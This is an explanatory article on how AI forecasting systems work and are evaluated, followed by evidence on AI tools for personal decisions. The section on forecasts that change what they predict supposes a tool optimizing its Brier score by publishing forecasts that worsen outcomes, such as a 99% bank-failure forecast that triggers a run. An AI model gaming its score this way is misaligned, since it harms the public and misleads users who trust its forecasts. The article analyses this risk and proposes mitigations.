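Forecasts are easier to judge than Community Notes because we eventually find out what happened. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that will have a clear answer within a few months. Governments and companies often need answers to other kinds of questions, and there is much less evidence about how well AI forecasts those.

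### From a vague question to a probability

Suppose a coffee importer has containers stuck in a port where dockworkers walked out two weeks ago. She asks a forecasting tool, "Is this strike going to drag on?" The figures in this example are invented, but good systems use these steps.

The tool first has to turn the question into one whose answer can be checked. It might propose "Will the dockworkers still be on strike at noon on 1 April?" and use the union's announcements to settle the answer. This differs slightly from what she wants to know, because the port may need weeks to clear the backlog after work resumes. Forethought suggests that the tool consider several versions of the question and explain how its answer could differ from what the user had in mind.

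Next the tool looks for a base rate, how often similar things have happened before. If 12 of 40 comparable dock strikes lasted this much longer, the starting estimate is 30%. The choice of comparison matters, because the rate for strikes in all industries might be only 10%. The forecasting platform Metaculus surveyed people who had built bots for its fall 2025 tournament. According to its review of the field, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), 40% of the top 15 prizewinners calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. Careful builders probably do many other things well, so this doesn't prove that using base rates led to the better results.

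The tool then searches the news and finds that a mediator has joined the talks and that union members will vote on an offer on Thursday. Good systems search repeatedly and use the first results to decide what to look for next. In one live test that the Metaculus review cites, removing search made the Brier score (lower is better) 3.6 times as high. AI can also read sources that few human forecasters would have time for. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

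Next, a language model makes an estimate. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the prompt that Metaculus uses for its own bots. The prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. In the importer's case, the mediator and the vote might lower the estimate from 30% to 22%.

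An AI system may give a different forecast each time it runs, so most builders combine several. If five runs give 12%, 18%, 22%, 25% and 60%, the median is 22% and the mean is 27%. The median is less affected by the 60%, which may be the result of a misread headline. Combining helps most when the models make different mistakes, and some builders add xAI's Grok for this reason. But adding more forecasts doesn't always help. In summer 2026, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten.

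The tool can also correct its calibration. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the estimate *p* to a new value *q*:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The builder chooses *a* and *b* to fit the tool's past results. If the tool's estimates have been too close to 50%, *b* is greater than 1. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, an estimate of 22% becomes 13%, and an estimate of 50% stays the same. Metaculus found that this kind of correction lowered bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016 on average.

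Many builders also forbid extreme answers, because Metaculus's scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Its head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*A*/*B*), where *A* and *B* are the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened. Suppose the tool puts the chance that a strike will continue at 1% and a rival puts it at 20%. The tool gains 21 points if the strike ends but loses 300 if it continues. With a 5% minimum, the tool would gain 17 points or lose 139.

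Finally, the tool explains its answer. It might tell the importer that the chance is 13%, that the mediator is the main reason the chance is below the base rate, and that it will rise sharply if members reject Thursday's offer. Explanations help users notice mistakes, such as the tool considering a strike at the wrong port. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning of three companies' AI forecasters alongside probabilities from experts and from the Metaculus community.

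All this costs surprisingly little. Per question, prizewinners in fall 2025 averaged about 28 model calls, and the top 15 spent about $1.40. The five best scaffolds added between 5 and 11 points per question, roughly as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. A small bug can undo much of that gain. One leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error.

### What a good score means

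The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)² over a set of questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster says 70% on ten questions and seven of the events happen, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. Always saying 50% would give 0.25, which is worse.

Anyone who knows that about 70% of such events happen can get the 0.21 without studying the individual questions. A forecaster who can tell which events are more likely might say 90% for the seven that happen and 20% for the three that don't, and would score 0.019. Scores are therefore comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions or someone adjusts the scores for difficulty. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 67% of yes/no questions resolved "no", so answering 33% every time would have scored about 0.22.

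A ranking can also reward gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on one election that is a toss-up. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25 whoever wins (lower is better). A gambler picks a winner and answers every question at 95% or 5% to match. If the guess is right, the gambler scores 0.0025 and probably wins the tournament, and if it is wrong, the gambler scores 0.9025. The gambler does much worse on average, but the prize goes to whoever finishes first in that tournament. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns about this strategy. Tournaments can reduce the problem by asking about many unrelated events and giving less weight to questions that depend on each other, as Metaculus does in its bot-only questions.

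### Training on resolved questions

Developers can use resolved questions to train a model as well as to test it. They give the model a question and articles published before the outcome, and have it reason to several forecasts. They score the forecasts against what happened, then adjust the model to make the reasoning behind the better ones more likely. Training takes many questions because a single outcome can favor an overconfident forecast. If an event with a 70% chance happens, a forecast of 95% scores better than one of 70%, and the model can learn that 95% was too high only from many similar questions.

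The start-up Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in this way. Its score on past Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Metaculus review describes other teams that improved small models substantially but did not match the best models of the time. Such training could make good forecasts cheaper, but much of the evidence comes from past questions, which are an unreliable test.

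The order of the training questions matters too. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that has learned who won a presidential election can work out who won the primary of the winner's party. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but it doesn't give the model practice at forecasting far ahead, because each question comes soon after the model has learned how the previous ones turned out.

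### How close the bots are to the best people

Metaculus compares bots with people in a series of tournaments now called FutureEval. In spring 2026, it asked bots 327 questions. It also gave ten Pros, people it had chosen for their excellent forecasting records, 99 of the questions that could be scored. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it among themselves. Bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions the Pros also answered.

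The table shows how the bot team did against the Pro team. The last column converts the scores into how much less probability, in relative terms, the bots typically gave to the actual outcome than the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | Typical shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
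| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

Neither 2026 gap is distinguishable from chance. For the summer result, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

The best individual Pros are still ahead of the bots. They took the top four places in Wilson's summer ranking of individuals and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Averaging may help the bots more than the Pros, because the Pros have already seen each other's forecasts, so each Pro's answer partly reflects the group's.

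The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI took the top two places in September 2026, and Hindustan Times adds that another AI came fifth. No AI had won the cup before. Luck matters a great deal because a cup has only about fifty questions. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches. FutureEval is better evidence because it compares whole teams on more questions.

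Some builders have also made money by betting. FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade on future events. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Such an extreme result is weak evidence of how the typical bot performs, because the many people who lost their stakes don't get written about.

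ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Half its questions come from datasets, such as economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the British start-up Cassi were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

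But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences between the question sets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. However, FutureEval's Pros could talk to each other and still only tied with the bots.

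The ForecastBench result is also harder to interpret because the questions come with the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price. The score in August was 70.9, on an index where 50 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. ForecastBench's own basic bots scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both below the score for copying it.

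Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Most systems on the list therefore offer no improvement on the public market price. They could still be valuable on the many questions that have no market, but these scores don't measure their performance on such questions.

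### How past events leak into tests

Because live tests are slow, developers often use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events and try to restrict it to what people knew beforehand. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answer can still reach the model.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 can infer from the date that the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 dataset had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in another dataset. Test designers can prevent this by including only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the test date.

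Questions that developers write from news reports after the event have a related flaw, because nobody would have thought to ask some of them beforehand. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, and that detail strongly suggests that one was. Simple classifiers with no information about the future answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions correctly.

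Search engines leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One page, supposedly from January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October. Someone had presumably updated the page without changing its date. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engine selects them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

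The outcome may also be in the model's training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for that data, but later training can add newer information, and the stated date may be a few months too early. Telling the model to forecast as if the outcome were unknown doesn't solve this. A milder problem affects comparisons between two models on the same backtest. FutureSearch notes that the more recently trained model may search better because its training covered more news from the period, even if that news didn't include the outcome.

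These flaws undermined early claims of superhuman forecasting. In 2024, a system by Phan and others scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the crowd's 0.0952. The Metaculus review reports that the advantage did not hold on a different set of questions. It also appeared only after the researchers recalibrated the AI's forecasts but not the crowd's.

A live tournament avoids all of this because the answers don't exist when the bots reply. Organisers still have to stop bots from copying people, so Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts. Feedback is also slow, so some builders use backtests to choose a design and live results to evaluate it, while others practise on automatically generated questions that resolve quickly.

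### Longer horizons and new kinds of event

FutureEval's spring 2026 questions resolved by May and included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider them nearly settled. Good Judgment complains that these questions are not about the novel geopolitical situations and emerging risks its clients ask about.

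Testing long-range forecasts is hard even in principle. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a set of events, another gives 60%, and the true chance is 70%. The better forecaster's expected advantage in squared error is only (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09. The expected advantage equals the usual 95% margin of error only after about 320 independent questions. For ten-year forecasts, that means writing 320 unrelated questions and then waiting ten years, by which time the forecasting tool will be obsolete.

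Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one study of 25-year forecasts made by people, which doesn't show how well AI would forecast that far ahead. Finnveden proposes testing a model trained only on old text. This would produce results immediately, but the leaks just described could make them unreliable.

Base rates also help least with events that have few precedents, such as advances in AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one before the year ended. A single miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, but forecasters have underestimated AI year after year. Astral Codex Ten considers two explanations. Forecasters may be making one large mistake that affects many related questions,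 or starting from history and adjusting slightly may work badly in this field.

Forecasting tools will answer questions even in areas where they have no record of doing well. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a demonstration of Metaculus's Autocast, which accepts almost any question. He and a Metaculus director asked it for the probability of a war between the United States and China, and of AI killing 80% of humanity by 2100. A good record of forecasting quarterly car deliveries gives little reason to trust either estimate. Forethought proposes that tools warn users when a question falls outside the areas in which they have done well.

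### Conditional forecasts and "what if we do this?"

Decision-makers mostly want to know what will happen if they act. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition holds. Even a perfect one can lead to a bad decision, because the condition and the outcome may share a cause.

Take a company that is thinking of cutting its prices. It usually cuts them when a rival enters the market, which also tends to cost it customers. Suppose these are the true probabilities:

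| | Chance the company cuts prices | Chance it loses customers if it cuts | Chance it loses customers if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival enters (50%) | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| No rival enters (50%) | 20% | 10% | 20% |

A correct conditional forecast puts the chance of losing customers at 50% if the company cuts prices and 32% if it doesn't, even though a cut lowers the chance whether or not a rival enters. The chance is higher with a cut only because the company usually cuts prices when there is a rival. If it always cut prices, the chance would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. If it never cut them, the chance would be 50%. Managers who see only the conditional forecast might wrongly conclude that price cuts drive customers away.

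A forecaster can correct for this by estimating each row separately and weighting the rows by how likely they are, as in the last calculation. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI could do this with many causes at once. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine. The method works only if the tool includes the factors that matter and estimates every combination well. The tool must also not hold fixed anything that the action itself changes. If price cuts work by discouraging people from trying the rival's product, comparing only people who had tried it would hide the benefit.

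Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. When the condition doesn't come true, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. If the condition holds one time in ten, separating the two forecasters takes 3,200 questions instead of 320. A causal forecast is even harder to score, since nobody can observe what the same company would have earned at the other price.

The Forecasting Research Institute has found a way round this in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure the range of outcomes and the effect of the decision. The real world is much harder to predict than a game, but the researchers hope to learn how much accuracy AI loses when it moves from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones.

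In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought that AI was behind superforecasters on conditional forecasts. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Its confidence may be justified, but the sales don't show how accurate the forecasts are.

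### Automated scenario planning

Some decisions call for a range of possible futures more than for one probability. Consider a government that might ban exports of a mineral used in batteries. Forethought's scenario tool would work roughly like this:

1. It fills in missing details, such as whether the ban covers refined metal. The user can choose an answer or have the tool try several.
2. It identifies the main actors, perhaps mining companies, foreign battery makers and a neighbouring country with its own mines, and researches each one.
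3. Language models play the actors and make decisions month by month. Another model, the "game master", judges the results, such as how far prices rise.
4. The tool repeats the simulation hundreds of times.
5. It looks for patterns. Trade retaliation might occur mostly in runs in which the neighbour refuses to increase its own exports.
6. The user asks follow-up questions, such as what happens if the ban starts after an election.

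If 150 of 500 runs end in retaliation, the tool may report a 30% chance. The margin of error from the limited number of runs is about 4 percentage points. With 50,000 runs it would shrink to 0.4 points, but the estimate might be no closer to the truth. If the game master makes governments more aggressive than they really are, extra runs won't correct that error.

The simulations are hard to check. Scenarios about 2030 can't be compared with events until 2030, and even then only one path will have happened. If the tool gave that path a 10% chance, it may have been wrong, or something unlikely may have happened. Forethought suggests running the tool on historical situations and comparing its near-term results with expert forecasts. It accepts that neither test can fully distinguish real insight from a coherent story. Better forecasting could help, because the game master could base some of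 its judgements on tested forecasts.

Scenario planners have a different objection. They think the exercise matters more than its output. A minister who has spent a day playing the neighbouring country's president may remember that president's incentives in a crisis. Officials who plan together may discover that two departments each expect the other to act. They would learn neither from a report that arrives in fifteen minutes, however good it is. Forethought partly agrees, since it thinks scenarios are meant to stretch people's thinking. It suggests working with planners to find out which parts of the exercise to automate.

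The objection is weaker for a small organisation that could never afford a workshop. A government could sensibly compromise by letting AI play the foreign actors and prepare the background, while officials still make their own side's decisions.

### Automated open-source intelligence

Forecasters also need to know what is happening now, and automated open-source intelligence (OSINT) can help them find out. In Forethought's design, a reader could select a statement in a news story and get a short report on the likely motives behind it.

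Suppose a mining company announces it is postponing a new mine for environmental reasons. The tool's database of facts and earlier inferences about companies and people might include that the company has a large loan due in March and has twice delayed payments to suppliers. An analysis engine compares the announcement with these records and produces competing explanations. The environmental concerns may be real, the company may be short of cash, or it may be waiting for a subsidy. A summariser then gives the reader the main evidence for each.

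Forethought would also let readers enter their own starting beliefs and see the resulting probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an explanation by how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that the company is short of cash, and late payments are four times as likely if it is than if it isn't. The odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, and the chance rises to 63%. A reader who starts at 10% ends at 31%. They still disagree, but each can see which part of the disagreement comes from the evidence.

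This can easily produce false confidence. If two newspapers report the late payments from the same leaked document and the tool counts them as separate evidence, the first reader's 63% becomes 87%. The "four times as likely" is also a guess, and there is no obvious way to check it. Companies rarely admit their real motives, so the right answer may never be known. The most important information is often private, and organisations that know they are being monitored can choose what to reveal.

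One way to test the tool is to have it make forecasts based on its explanations. For example, if the company is short of cash, it should be more likely to sell an asset or issue new shares by June. Checking enough of these forecasts would show whether the tool's explanations are any good, although a wrong theory can still produce a correct forecast. Forethought recommends building a record in a single field first, one where motives are fairly clear and outcomes become public, such as how companies behave around their earnings reports.

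### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts. The discussion so far has left this out, which is reasonable for a hidden tournament entry but not for a famous public tool. For example, a forecast that hospitals will be overwhelmed may persuade enough people to stay at home that the hospitals cope, while a forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail.

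Suppose the chance that hospitals are overwhelmed is 60% if nobody hears a warning, and every ten percentage points in an AI tool's published forecast lower that chance by five. If the tool publishes 60%, the actual chance falls to 30% and the forecast looks alarmist. If it publishes 40%, the actual chance is also 40%, so the forecast is accurate, but hospitals are more likely to be overwhelmed than if it had published 60%. A tool optimized only for its Brier score would publish something close to 40%.

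Two different forecasts of a bank's failure can both be accurate if depositors react to the forecast. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, because depositors stay calm. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they panic and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are then both perfectly calibrated, but their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.0099, where lower is better. The 99% forecast scores better even though it causes the panic, because the outcome is more certain after a panic.

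A model that trains only on old questions can't learn to exploit its influence on events, since its answers have no effect on the past. The danger comes from training on live outcomes that the tool's own forecasts have influenced. Developers can leave such questions out of the training data, or score a sealed forecast that nobody acts on. A public tool could also state what it expects if people carry on as usual, although nobody can score that forecast if people change what they do.

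This will most likely happen first in financial markets. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane told AFP that AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect, because some customers use them when they trade. AI forecasters also rely on market prices. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which the AI did about as well as the market and wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. If many systems both follow prices and help to set them, a shared mistake can move a price, which the systems then treat as independent confirmation. A tool could make this easier to notice by showing its estimate both with and without market prices.

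## AI help with personal decisions

Many people ask AI about personal decisions, though these seldom have outcomes as clear as those of forecasts. In a survey by the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, 68% of people aged 15 to 22 had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to find information and 33% for companionship. The survey covered 15,925 people in 16 countries between May and August 2026, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of those countries, so the percentages are approximate.

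KIRO 7's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* describes a US survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24. About 18% mainly used AI for personal and relationship support, and 39% mainly used it as a practical tool. CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship* covers a 2025 survey in which half of American teenagers distrusted AI's advice, but 33% had discussed serious matters with AI instead of with people.

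### A briefing with options and unknowns

Suppose the woman with the job offer has until Friday to reply. Forethought has sketched three tools that could help her, and the details of her case below are invented. The first tool, deep briefing, works like a chief of staff. It needs the offer letter, a short conversation about what matters to her and, if she agrees, access to her email and calendar. It then works in five steps:

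1. It researches the employer, the new city and how similar moves have turned out for other people.
2. It works out who else the decision affects and what they want.
3. It adds options beyond yes and no, such as asking to work remotely for six months, and looks for the weak points in each.
4. It lists what nobody knows yet. It looks up whatever is easy to find, and for the rest it explains what finding out would take.
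5. It writes a short brief with a confidence level beside each point. She can expand any part or change an assumption and have the tool redo the analysis.

The brief might show that the job pays $12,000 a year more after tax, but that each year she would spend $8,400 more on rent and $3,000 on monthly trips home, leaving a gain of $600. It might mark the rent figure as reliable and the estimate of her chances of promotion as much less certain.

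The main danger is that a brief can leave out important context and look just as thorough. Her sister looks after her son two afternoons a week, and no email mentions this because nobody needed to write it down. Paying for childcare instead would cost $300 a month, which would turn the $600 annual gain into an annual loss of $3,000.

Generic advice is another weakness. Forethought notes that language models are good at standard advice for standard situations and get worse as more depends on the details. Chatbots, like people, are also far more likely to suggest doing more than to suggest cutting back, according to *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (University of Bath, 2025). A brief with this bias might recommend a course and a mentor but never suggest dropping the project that makes her want to leave.

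Forethought suggests starting with purchases such as second-hand cars, where buyers face similar problems with no single right answer. That seems sensible, because the tool's builder can reuse the research and learn which facts buyers tend to leave out.

### A coach that asks questions

The woman may already have the facts and still not know what she wants. Forethought's coach, called reflection scaffolding, would first agree with her on what kind of help she is looking for. It could draw on her journal, voice notes, calendar and, optionally, video of her reactions. It would use these to form guesses about how she thinks, which would be encrypted and stored on her device.

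The coach lets her do most of the talking. It might point out that she has called the job "a step I should take" three times, and ask who thinks she should take it. She comes away with a clearer idea of what she wants, and perhaps an experiment to try, such as spending an ordinary working week in the new city. The coach would check in with her afterwards. It would also watch for signs of a mental health crisis and refer her to professional help, because it isn't built to handle one.

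*Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype that shows how part of this could be done. The tool is based on the observation that people often learn what they care about only by comparing concrete options. The user describes the decision, and InDecision generates eight options that may challenge that description. The user narrows these to three. The tool then suggests up to six criteria that might explain the choice, and the user ranks, removes or redefines them. If the woman keeps "career growth", it might ask whether she means a senior title, new skills or higher pay later. The cycle repeats with eight new options until she is satisfied with her criteria.

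In a study by Castañeda and colleagues, eleven people used the AI tool InDecision on important decisions of their own. Some who had thought they faced a yes-or-no choice discovered options in between. But participants forgot many of their ideas between steps, and some weren't sure whether the questions were meant to help them or to inform the software. The researchers did not follow up on whether anyone decided better. The tool may also influence a decision through the options it offers. If seven of eight options involve moving, a user may conclude that she wants to move.

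*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the behavioural research company BIT, compares an AI that asks questions with one that gives direct advice. BIT gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of problems that tend to produce biased answers. One group had no AI, and another could open a chatbot if they wished. Two more groups had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem. The chatbot gave advice to one of these groups. For the other, it was told to encourage reflection without giving the answer.

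| Problem | Size of the bias without AI | With direct AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sticking with a worse meeting room because of money already spent | 29 points | 16 points |
| Switching to a worse taxi route because the better one had bad luck once | 32 points | 10 points |
| Letting a random number influence an estimate of daily US births | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

Direct advice clearly helped with these three problems. The questioning version made no significant difference on the meeting room problem and did significantly worse than direct advice on the taxi route problem. On a fourth problem, about magazine subscriptions, direct advice backfired. The AI correctly identified one option as a decoy meant to make another look attractive, but then recommended that other option.

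Most of these problems have better and worse answers, which favours a tool that gives answers. The problems closest to a question of values were two moral dilemmas about killing one person to save five. People who saw them in one particular order answered more consistently after using the questioning version. Neither version helped with similar problems once BIT took the AI away. Only 65% of the questioning group finished the survey, compared with 70% of the direct-advice group and 94% of those without AI. The people who finished may have been unusually patient with AI, so the effects on everyone else could be smaller.

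Forethought also warns that people with fixed beliefs may have the most to gain from a coach but be the least willing to try one.

### A guardian angel that interrupts

At 11:40 on Wednesday night, after an argument with her manager, the woman starts writing an email that accepts the offer. She had told herself she would wait until she talked to her sister on Thursday. In Forethought's design, a guardian angel would already be running in the background with access to her drafts, recent messages, calendar and earlier commitments. One set of classifiers would check for risky actions, such as making a legal commitment or leaking private information, and another would check for signs that she is tired, hurried or upset.

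The tool can then do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with reasons. In this case it might ask whether she still wants to talk to her sister first, and offer to hold the email until morning.

False alarms are the biggest practical problem, and the tool can reduce them by considering what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that she will regret an action, *r* the chance that a warning stops her, *L* the cost of the mistake and *c* the cost of the interruption. A warning is worthwhile when

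*p* > *c* / (*rL*)

Suppose each warning takes a minute of a user's time and she heeds half of them. If a badly worded email takes 30 minutes to put right, the tool should interrupt her only when the chance of regret is above about 7%. If a rash job acceptance would waste 200 hours, it should interrupt when the chance is above one in 6,000. The tool should therefore interrupt almost every job acceptance and let most emails through. If constant false alarms lead her to heed only 5% of warnings, the threshold for emails rises to 67%, and the tool can help with only the most obvious mistakes.

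The angel also needs the most intrusive access of the three designs, including to messages from people who never agreed to let it read them. Forethought would keep the data on the user's device where possible. That protects privacy but probably limits the tool to a smaller model, which may raise more false alarms. Forethought expects organisations in fields such as finance and law could be early customers. If the woman's current employer supplied her angel, the employer might see the job offer before she had told anyone.

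A tool for heated emails is a simpler place to start because it needs only the draft and the recipient. It can suggest a calmer version or recommend waiting before sending.

### Feeds and tutors

Most people make dozens of small decisions a day about what to read or watch. Forethought's aligned recommender could use delayed ratings to learn which items people are still glad of later:

1. A few days after showing a batch of items, the system asks the user about a handful of them.
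2. It trains a model to predict those answers from information it has for every item, such as the topic, how long the user stayed and what she looked at next.
3. It ranks new items by the predicted answer as well as by the chance that she will open them.

Suppose there is an 80% chance she watches a video of two celebrities quarrelling, but only a 20% chance she is glad on Sunday that she did. For an article about schools in the new city, the chances are 30% and 70%. A feed that maximises viewing picks the video, while one that multiplies the two chances picks the article, which scores 0.21 to the video's 0.16.

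Delayed ratings are scarce because people dislike surveys, and people may not remember an item or know whether it did them any good. The system also gets no data on items it never shows. According to Forethought, a good feed needs data about lasting preferences, but collecting that data may require a good feed. Forethought suggests combining several signals with an occasional longer interview. Users could also ask for what they want, such as something light but not mindless.

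A tutor's success is easier to measure. If the woman needs to learn statistics for the new job, a personalised learning system would ask about her deadline, test what she knows, work out which topics depend on others and fit short lessons into her week. A test a month later, without the tutor, would show how much she remembers. Developers could train the tutor on those results instead of on how much she enjoyed the lessons, since she may enjoy an easy lesson and learn little from it. Forethought's more ambitious version would monitor her work to identify what confuses her, which raises the privacy problem again.

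### Satisfaction, later approval and results

Advice about a job move has no equivalent of the statistics test, because how good it looks depends on when and what someone measures. Suppose the coach encourages the woman to accept, and she gives the conversation five stars that evening. Three months later she is lonely and thinks the move was a mistake. After three years she has friends and a better career than she would probably have had at home.

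Builders of these tools mostly want to use the middle measure, approval after reflection. It is better than a rating given the same night, but it depends on luck as well as good judgement. In BIT's taxi problem, for example, many people abandoned the better route after one missed flight, although an accurate app had told them that drivers were late 11% of the time on that route and 15% on the other. Similarly, the woman may blame a sensible decision if her new employer unexpectedly goes bankrupt. People can also talk themselves into approving of whatever they did, and a coach that runs its own check-ins could help them do it.

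A randomised trial would solve part of this problem. Researchers could give the tool to a random half of a group of people with job offers and compare the two halves a year later. In a large enough group, luck would affect both halves about equally. But if 70% of people approve of their decision without the tool and 75% with it, the trial would need about 1,250 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results would also take a year, whereas users can give a star rating the same evening, so companies will be tempted to use ratings instead.

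How often people use a tool is no better a measure. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) reports that over time people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

Expert opinion is another substitute for measuring outcomes. *When AI Gives Advice* had experts compare chatbot advice on well-being with top-voted advice from Reddit. They ranked the chatbots higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The comparison was demanding because Reddit users had already picked out the best human answers. However, the rankings don't measure what happens to people who take the advice.

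### What people do with everyday advice

The largest trial of ordinary personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about mood and well-being before and after the conversation, and again two to three weeks later.

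By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. People were not much more cautious when the stakes were high, and more than 60% still followed the advice. Of the three topics, people followed advice about careers least often, at 64.8%.

The advice made no lasting difference to well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but at the follow-up there was no difference between the groups. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

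This is weaker evidence against AI advice than it may seem. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. And two or three weeks is too short for many decisions to show a benefit, since someone who got good advice about a job offer might not have started the job yet.

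The trial offers some reassurance about safety. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter blocked them all. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such message. But participants came from the general population and had only one conversation each, so the result is weak evidence about people in crisis or months of heavy use.

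When GPT-4o had personal details from the participants' questionnaires, slightly more of them followed its advice (77.7%, compared with 73.6% when it didn't). Participants who got this personalised advice also had slightly better well-being at the follow-up, although no better than the hobby group. This gives some support to designs that gather context, but it also means that personal data makes a tool more influential, whether or not its advice is good.

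*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from the two personalised versions, perhaps because the personalisation felt presumptuous. Over the five days, people became more willing to follow the advice and felt closer to the chatbot with all three versions.

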